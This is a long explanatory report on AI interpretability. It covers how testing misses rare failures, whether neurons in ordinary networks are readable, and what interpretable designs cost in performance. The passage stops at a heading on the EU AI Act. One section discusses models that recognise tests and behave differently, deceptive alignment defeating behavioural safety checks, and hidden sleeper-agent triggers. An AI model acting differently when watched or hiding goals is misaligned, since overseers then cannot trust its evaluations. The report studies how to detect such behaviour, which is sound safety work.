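Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found an AUROC of only 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors who saw one alert at a time had no good way to notice these error rates.

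Continued testing is the best answer to such changes, and explanations would probably have helped less. A doctor could find the explanation of each alert reasonable and still not know that the model was missing most cases. But continued testing requires someone to record outcomes and compare them with the predictions, which can take a long time. In the Swedish trial, counting the interval cancers took two years of follow-up.

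### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Ruling out rarer failures takes more test cases. If a network passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand successful tests are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. To show that failures occur in fewer than one case in a million, a developer would need about three million successful tests that resemble real use.

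Even the Swedish trial was too small to reliably detect very rare failures. If some rare combination of features made the AI fail badly for one woman in a million, there was only about a 5% chance that even one of the 53,043 women in the AI group would be affected. Leaving such a failure undetected may be acceptable for a screening tool, since radiologists miss cancers too, but it is much less acceptable if a single failure could cause a catastrophe. A language model that answers 100 million requests a day and fails on one in a million would fail about 100 times a day.

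Testers can improve these odds by searching for inputs that are likely to cause trouble, but a failure may depend on an input that nobody would try. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, and trying them all at a million tests a day would take over 2,700 years. Access to the model's internals could help, because a probe like the one for sleeper agents might detect the trigger when someone uses it, although it can't find the trigger in advance.

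### Models that behave differently when tested

All these tests assume that a network will behave the same in use as in the test. That assumption is reasonable for a drug, or for a mammography network that receives only an image, but doubtful for a language model that can recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones.

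More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass any number of them. Developers can make the tests more realistic and monitor the model in use, but they still need to know whether the model recognised the tests, and its answers may not reveal that. This is the strongest reason to examine the model's activations. Activations can also mislead, so developers would still need behavioural tests to check what they find.

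## Whether the neurons of ordinary networks are already readable

If a person could name what each neuron in an ordinary network means, the network's internals would be much easier to examine. The case for special designs would also be weaker, because developers could train networks as usual and read the neurons afterwards. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that most neurons are readable, though much of the field had believed for years that they were too tangled to read.

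### The evidence for tangled neurons

The best-known tangled neuron belongs to InceptionV1 and responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in language models looked no easier. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, recounts both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

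*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of neurons responding to several features, though it was the usual explanation. For example, if a layer has two neurons and two features that lie along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gives more direct evidence that single neurons are the wrong units. InceptionV1 has a well-studied family of neurons that detect curves at different angles, but some angles have no neuron. Using sparse autoencoders, Gorton found features that fill several of these gaps. The autoencoders also split a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles into three features, one for each angle and one for both. When Gorton increased the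 penalty on feature activity, the feature for both shrank and the other two grew. These are selected examples, and Gorton doesn't claim they show a general trend.

Evidence from AlexNet is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons of another AlexNet matched human concepts far more often than random combinations of those neurons did. These results can both be true, because principal components are not random combinations.

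### Growth instead of packing

Cammarata thinks that he and others misread the old evidence. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he now believes that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, it should also respond to V shapes on other objects.

Cammarata blames the disorder in InceptionV1's deep layers on faults in the architecture, and says weak interpretability tools made the disorder look worse. Engineers have since improved such architectures to help deep layers learn. When he applied these improvements without changing the network's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This counts against the idea that disorder is unavoidable, but it also supports part of the case for interpretable design, because a change of architecture made nearly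 a whole layer readable even though nobody had intended that effect.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that neurons in the smaller networks represented coarser categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for specific cars. If networks packed unrelated features together when they ran out of neurons, the smaller networks should have had stranger mixtures instead.

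His own explanation for most of the remaining mixtures is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that branch off from its existing ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron respond to "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" might conclude that training had combined them arbitrarily.

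A shared history explains why two meanings occupy one neuron, but an analyst still can't tell from that neuron alone which meaning is present in a given text. Both the analyst and the network's later layers need information from other neurons to distinguish the two.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two *poles*. By his estimate, about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many also have minor, closely related uses. About 7% combine two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

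These percentages depend on how an auditor counts. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who ignores weak activations will find one job, while an auditor who includes them may find two or three. If a stricter auditor rejected a third of the poles that passed, the headline figure would drop from 90% to 60%.

Automated tools can also make the opposite mistake. One tool listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". Cammarata regards the percentages as a rough guide and thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter more. But people can usually find a connection between two inputs after seeing them, so the 90% is hard to interpret unless the auditor decided in advance what counts as a connection.

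Other researchers raised similar doubts. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. In October, before Goodfire published its technical results, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America.

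### Circuits made of neurons

Some of the best evidence for studying neurons came from outside Goodfire. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked neurons by their influence on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their mean activations. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, so the circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

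Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured the output of the MLP block, where the contributions of all its neurons are mixed, instead of the neurons' activations inside the block. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights of (1, −1, 0.5), it changes three coordinates of the output, by 2, −2 and 1, so a researcher who treats the coordinates as units will count three active units instead of one. Arora and colleagues found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used the activations inside the block.

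Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the original network, so they don't introduce the reconstruction error that autoencoder features do. But finding a small circuit doesn't prove that each neuron in it has one meaning, and verb agreement is a simple task. Arora and colleagues studied a harder one, in which the model must identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the state, and could change the model's output by intervening on them.

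### Goodfire's tests of sparsity and descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed Cammarata's essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

First, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss was 2, the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Weak activations therefore matter little on average, which partly justifies ignoring them when labelling a neuron, although they could still have a large effect on a rare kind of text.

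The second experiment tested how many functions a neuron has. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron to fire and which later ones use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it seem similar. They then grouped its firings into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

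Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model estimated the neuron's activation for each token from the description. Where the neuron was highly active, these estimates repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, relative to the most that they could have repaired.
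- The agents wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it seems, because random passages are easy to reject. A judge with the description "places in the western United States" would do well on the Colorado neuron, since few random passages mention such places. The 95% is also a poor guide to how often the neuron would fire in a passage flagged using the description. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron will fire in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

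The 73% figure is stronger evidence, because the estimates had to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. This test and the third both concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons are easiest to describe when they activate strongly, and that they have most of their influence then.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most audits describe a neuron by the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead describes a neuron by its effect. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the Jacobian lens can translate this vector into words.

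One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about software for cracking passwords and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, first for the program John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. An automatically generated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John".

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is narrower than Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can still be active for unrelated reasons, as the "John" neuron is, as long as it doesn't add two unrelated concepts at once. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so the count could miss others.

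A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Without any further training, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into a model. This last result is the most relevant to safety, because the auditor didn't know in advance what to look for.

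### Larger models use more neurons

The sparsity result in Goodfire's paper came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons must stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number also rose in the other three families of *dense* models, which have no separate experts:

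| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A person reading one label per second would need 79 hours to read the labels of 286,000 neurons, all for a single token. The verb circuit has only 200 neurons because it accounts for one choice between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict text.

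inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's test made its model look sparser than it is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that is always active, and Goodfire left it untouched. Once the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share to 12%.

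The router may also make neurons look more precise than they are. If a router sends an expert only computer code, even a neuron that responds vaguely can seem to have a specific meaning. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. So far, inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

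The study shows that the work of reading neurons grows quickly with the size of the model. It doesn't measure whether a person can label an individual neuron, so a large model could need hundreds of thousands of neurons and every one could still be readable.

### Compression between the layers

Readable neurons and superposition may both exist, in different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks that are close to full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, partly because compressing features everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The residual stream also has much less room. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire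 method that breaks a network's weights into components, which found fewer working components in the MLP blocks than neurons.

Language models store far more facts than they have neurons, but their neurons could still be readable, because a fact doesn't need a neuron of its own. For example, a network could have ten neurons for countries and five for topics such as "capital" and "currency". The neuron for France adds 2 to the scores of "Paris", "euro" and three other answers about France. The neuron for "capital" adds 2 to the scores of ten capitals. When both are active, "Paris" scores 4 and every other answer scores 2 or less, so 15 readable neurons can store 50 facts.

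Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of how MLP blocks store facts in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*. They construct a block directly from a list of facts, without training, and prove that it stores them at the best rate information theory allows. That rate depends on the number of weights, and each neuron in a large model has thousands of them. Their result shows how facts can be stored efficiently, but it does not show that trained models store them in readable neurons. In experiments on trained models, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

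Compression in the residual stream would still make it hard to read the connections between neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe this problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Suppose one neuron represents Colorado and writes along the direction (1, 0), while a later neuron represents French verbs and reads along (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.6, so the neurons appear strongly connected. If they are never active together, the connection does nothing useful in the computation and exists only because the stream has too few dimensions to keep every direction separate. Anthropic's researchers had already observed that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

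Turner and colleagues still regard neurons as polysemantic, but their argument doesn't depend on this, since interference would remain even with a perfect set of readable units. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expresses a compatible view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He describes MLP blocks as fairly sparse and already tractable, but expects researchers to need other tools for attention and the residual stream.

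### From readable neurons to an understood network

Newsroom America also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood. There is no accepted measure of this, so the number is best read as a judgement that almost everything is still unexplained. It is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which refers to labels for neurons rather than the whole computation. Two networks with identical units can give different outputs if the next layer combines those units differently.

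The connections are probably much harder to read than the neurons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a reliable short rule for only 1.5% of the MLP weights they tested in an ordinary model trained on short stories. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Researchers could test the claim about labels fairly directly. They would pick neurons at random from models of several sizes, decide beforehand what counts as one job, and write the descriptions using one set of texts. Judges would then apply the descriptions to new texts that include near misses, such as passages about other shipwrecks for the Titanic neuron. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim.

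Researchers could test whether a neuron's meanings accumulate in small steps or arbitrarily by showing judges an early meaning, such as "iy", and asking which of several later meanings belongs to the same neuron. If the meanings accumulate arbitrarily, the judges will do no better than chance.

Finding out whether readable neurons make the network understandable requires a harder test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than reading the prompt alone does. Suggested test cases include patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense text, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

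Suppose people who read only the prompt correctly predict whether a jailbreak will work in 70% of cases. If they reach 71% when they also see descriptions of the active neurons, the descriptions have added almost nothing, even if they are all accurate. If they reach 95%, developers will have much less reason to replace an ordinary architecture with one designed to be readable. The main remaining reason would be that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the next model's neurons will be equally readable.

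## Whether interpretability costs performance

The usual objection to building interpretability into networks is that it makes them worse. This can mean that a network is less accurate however long it trains, that it needs more computing power to reach the same accuracy, or that someone first has to label a great deal of data with concepts. Methods differ in which of these drawbacks they have. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers need no concept labels but enormous amounts of compute, while Steerling-8B needs little extra compute but billions of labelled passages.

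### The Rashomon set

The most general argument that interpretability needn't reduce accuracy concerns the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains every model that is almost as good as the best one:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the family of models under consideration, L is the error, f* is the best model and ε is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong in at most 21%. Semenova and colleagues (2022), cited by Madsen and colleagues, showed that these sets are large in practice and contain models with very different structures. Rudin's claim that an interpretable model is often among the equally good ones depends on the sets being this large and varied.

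Noise is one reason the set can be large. Whether someone is arrested again within two years depends partly on chance and on events that court records don't contain. Suppose that no model, however complicated, could use the records to predict correctly in more than 70% of cases. A short list of rules might still reach 69%. A test on 1,000 people has a margin of error of almost three points, so the rules would be hard to distinguish from the best possible model.

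The argument also depends on the inputs being meaningful. In a table of court data, the columns are things like age and prior offences, so a rule that uses three of them is easy to read. A rule that uses three pixels would be just as short, but a reader would learn nothing from it, and it would probably classify photographs badly. Even where a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find, because finding the best small decision tree is computationally hard in general.

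### Tabular data

On tabular data, a common interpretable alternative to a black box is the *generalised additive model* (GAM), which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A person can plot each curve and see, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. A GA²M also includes functions of pairs of inputs, which a person can view as contour plots.

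Neither a GAM nor a GA²M can represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once. Suppose a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three switches are on. Knowing the positions of any two switches doesn't help predict whether it will fail, so the best GAM and the best GA²M (by squared error) both predict a 50% risk for every setting. A Rashomon set for this problem could contain a million neural networks but no accurate GA²M. The set would contain a decision tree with eight leaves, but with 20 switches the tree would need more than a million leaves.

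Real tabular datasets are rarely dominated by high-order interactions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that generalized additive models (GAMs) lose performance on datasets that are, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small. The paper also reports that gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. A developer who insists on a deep network for such data may therefore be giving up accuracy as well as interpretability.

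*XNNTab* (2025) compares an interpretable neural network, built with a sparse autoencoder, with other models. The network matched XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on four others. It beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, but only equalled logistic regression on one. The comparisons with newer neural networks are less reliable because those networks' scores come from other papers, which used different training procedures.

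Some models that count as interpretable in such comparisons are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular GA²M programs learn contour plots so irregular that nobody can check them against expert knowledge. A model with 20 inputs can also have 20 curves and as many as 190 pairwise plots. Koike instead restricts the effect of each pair of inputs to a single smooth bump, which may be wider on one side. On six benchmarks, this was about as accurate as standard GAMs and came close to the more complex GA²Ms. Interpretability therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on most tabular datasets, but a comparison that counts an unreadable model as interpretable will understate the loss.

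### Image classifiers and incomplete concepts

How much accuracy a concept bottleneck model loses depends on how strictly it keeps to its concepts. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three numbers and two concepts, a model that used only the named concepts could be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained model did far better because its concept scores leaked information about the third number. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore suggest that interpretability had not reduced performance, even though the model's explanations were no longer faithful.

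Accuracy figures for concept bottlenecks mean little without a measure of leakage. A strict bottleneck seems to lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe a later design, the concept embedding model, as relaxing the bottleneck to recover accuracy. A fair test of a prototype network must compare the same convolutional network with and without the prototypes.

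### Six vision transformers

Ordinary networks also differ in how readable they are. If readability and performance conflicted, more capable networks should tend to be less readable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four were *foundation models*, which learn general-purpose features from images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or from images paired with text (CLIP and SigLIP).

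The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the end of each network, and chose the ones that mattered most for classifying 559 photographs. For each feature, participants saw a generated image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where it was active. They then did one of two tasks. In the *localizability* task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the *semanticity* task, they described the feature in their own words.

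Some features are active across half an image and others only in a tiny spot, so a random click is more likely to hit the first kind. The scoring corrects for this. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower activation than the clicked one, and let m be the share with a lower activation than the image's average. A click on an above-average pixel scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

If 70% of pixels have below-average activation and the clicked pixel has a higher activation than 94% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. A pixel with exactly average activation always scores 0.5.

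The descriptions received two scores, both calculated by other neural networks. *Plausibility* is how well a description matches the image regions that activate the feature, and *agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions are. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labelled images) | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 |
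| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0% | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The differences in plausibility are larger than they look, because mismatched descriptions already score 0.19. ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on every measure. People's confidence was unreliable, since they felt surest about DINOv2, which came last for both localizability and agreement.

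The foundation models were better at classifying ImageNet photographs. But across all six networks, Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent.

Six networks are too few to support this conclusion, because a correlation across six has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 with classification accuracy and from −0.54 to −0.77 with the region task, which suggests a trade-off, but those for grouping parts were close to zero. The results are compatible with a moderate trade-off or with none. The comparison may also favour the two networks that learned from labels, because the researchers chose features by their importance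 for ImageNet's categories.

DINOv3 is the most encouraging case. Its training encourages features to respond to small areas, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability while being one of the most capable networks in the study. Across the six networks, the concentration of feature activity had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. A change in training might therefore make features more interpretable with little or no loss of performance, but testing this would require two networks that differ only in that change.

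### A flaw in earlier tests of readability

Borowski and colleagues asked people to use example images to choose which of two new photographs would strongly activate a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the test on more networks. Colin and colleagues suspected that participants could succeed by elimination, using only what the unit doesn't respond to.

They repeated the test, replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking. These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have been right 50% of the time. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

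Baselines differ between networks, so ignoring them can reverse a comparison. In the earlier study, ResNet-50 seemed more readable than the transformer, scoring 83% against 80%. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer scored about 26 points above its own. Earlier claims about which architectures are more readable, and therefore about whether readability declines as networks improve, need to be checked for this error.

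### The price of sparse weights

In language models, sparse weights are the clearest example of how a developer can gain interpretability by using more compute instead of giving up accuracy. Gao and colleagues made circuits 16 times smaller, but a sparse transformer takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary one of comparable capability. If the ordinary model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

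Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply blocks of numbers. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip either spends most of its time multiplying by zero or has to use slower, general-purpose circuits. On an H100 chip, the block-multiplying circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the general-purpose circuits about 60 trillion. Training adds to the inefficiency because it involves calculating gradients even for weights that are currently zero, since any of them might grow large enough to replace a nonzero one. Gao and colleagues expect better software to recover some of the loss, but think sparse models can never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

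Capability also trades off directly against interpretability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. A developer can therefore recover lost performance with a bigger model, but nobody has yet found a way to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the 8 billion weights in Steerling-8B.

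The trade-off depends on how interpretability is measured. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each feature in a circuit with an on-off switch. A feature that still works this way is easier to explain because its strength doesn't matter. Models with more nonzero weights generally performed better after this change, which is the opposite of the result for circuit size. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

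### How Steerling-8B's cost changes with scale

A small loss of performance in a small model might become a large one in a large model. To find out, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without a concept layer, using both the common next-word architecture and the fill-in-the-blank (diffusion) architecture of Steerling-8B. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that all used the same compute. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget:

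L(C) = a × C^α

A more negative exponent α means that the loss falls faster as compute C grows.

| Architecture | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Fill in the blank | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The loss of the next-word model with concepts falls steeply with compute because the concept layer is an unusually heavy burden on small models, and that burden shrinks as they grow. Madsen and colleagues used the same library of 33,732 concepts for every model, and in the smallest one the concept layer held about 89% of the parameters. They don't claim that the concept layer helps large models, although these numbers would imply it if taken literally. For each thousandfold increase in compute, the loss with concepts would fall about 7% further than the loss without them (1000^−0.01 = 0.93).

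They summarise the result as a "small, fixed" offset rather than a growing penalty. Curves with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart, but they did find that the penalty didn't grow over the narrow range they tested. The ordinary models were trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, while Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², 760 times as many as the largest of them. Extrapolating from the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72, but this doesn't show how low an ordinary model's loss would have been at that scale.

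The burden is light at 8 billion parameters partly because the concept library is small. Each named concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so 33,732 concepts use about 276 million parameters. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. In a model of the same width, one million concepts would need 8.2 billion parameters, as many as Steerling-8B has in total.

In their tests on smaller models, some constraints reduced capability and others did not. Removing the residual lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from about 0.36 to 0.31, where guessing gives 0.25. But continuing to supply the true concept labels half the time, instead of phasing them out, raised the score for how well concepts matched their descriptions from about 2.6 to 3.7 out of 5, with no loss of capability.

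### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues also report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the average scores, in per cent, on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base model | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
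| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The 10% is relative to the six other base models' average score of 57.8. Steerling-8B scores 11% below that average and 23% below the best of them, OLMo 2. After instruction training, the gap to the average grows to 26%. The other models' scores come mostly from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ. All six models are also old by 2026 standards.

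The main weakness of this comparison is that no version of Steerling-8B exists without the concept layer. The models in the table also differ in training data, architecture and the skill of their developers. These differences matter, since LLaMA2 and DeepSeek used more compute than Steerling-8B and still scored lower as base models. Some of them put Steerling-8B at a disadvantage, such as the small amount of mathematics and code in its training text. An overly aggressive schedule for hiding words also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak, though a later training stage repaired the damage. The concept layer could be responsible for most of the remaining gap or almost none of it.

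Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the answer, since it offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity. A larger laboratory could afford to test the question directly by repeating the main training run with the same text and no concept layer, which would measure the layer's effect on performance at this size. The original run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, or about $320,000 at an assumed $2 per hour.

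### The labour of labelling

Steerling-8B's training text consists of 11.1 billion short passages, each with concept labels. At one minute per passage, a person would need more than 90,000 working years to label them all. Guide Labs used a small model instead. Running that model over all the text would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, assuming roughly two operations per parameter for each word or word piece. That is 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

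Automation makes the labels easy to produce but leaves their quality uncertain. In a check of 12.2 million pairs of a concept and a passage, 98% scored at least 2 out of 5. But a 2 means only that the concept is "weakly present", and the scores came from the same language model that wrote the tags Guide Labs used to build its concepts. People rated a sample of only 50 passages, though their scores were slightly higher than the model's. The labels also record only which concepts a passage contains, so a missing label doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

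This approach works for general text because language models have already learned most of the concepts. In a specialised field such as radiology, a developer may still need experts to label the examples, and their time could cost more than the computing. Weight-sparse transformers need no labelling before training, but someone has to interpret each circuit by hand afterwards.

### The unmeasured cost at the frontier

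None of these experiments measures how much performance the most capable models would lose if they were designed to be interpretable. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a model that capable with sparse weights. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and looking for circuits in them that also occur in larger ordinary models.

A concept layer adds little enough overhead to try in frontier models, but Steerling-8B's training stopped after it had learned from example answers. Developers of leading models then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and carrying out long tasks. This extra training could raise or lower the overhead. Concepts that describe the topic of a passage may be poorly suited to planning, so the model might route more of its reasoning through the residual or encode it in the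 concept scores in ways the concept labels don't reveal. Or the concept layer might make little difference, because the transformer beneath it can still compute whatever the task requires. To find out, a developer would have to take two models that differ only in the concept layer through all the stages of training, then compare their leakage and reliance on the residual as well as their performance.

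## What a legal or technical requirement would have to specify

A regulator that requires a network to be interpretable has to decide who must understand it and how to test whether they do. Existing laws mostly avoid these decisions by requiring explanations of a system's outputs.

### The EU AI Act

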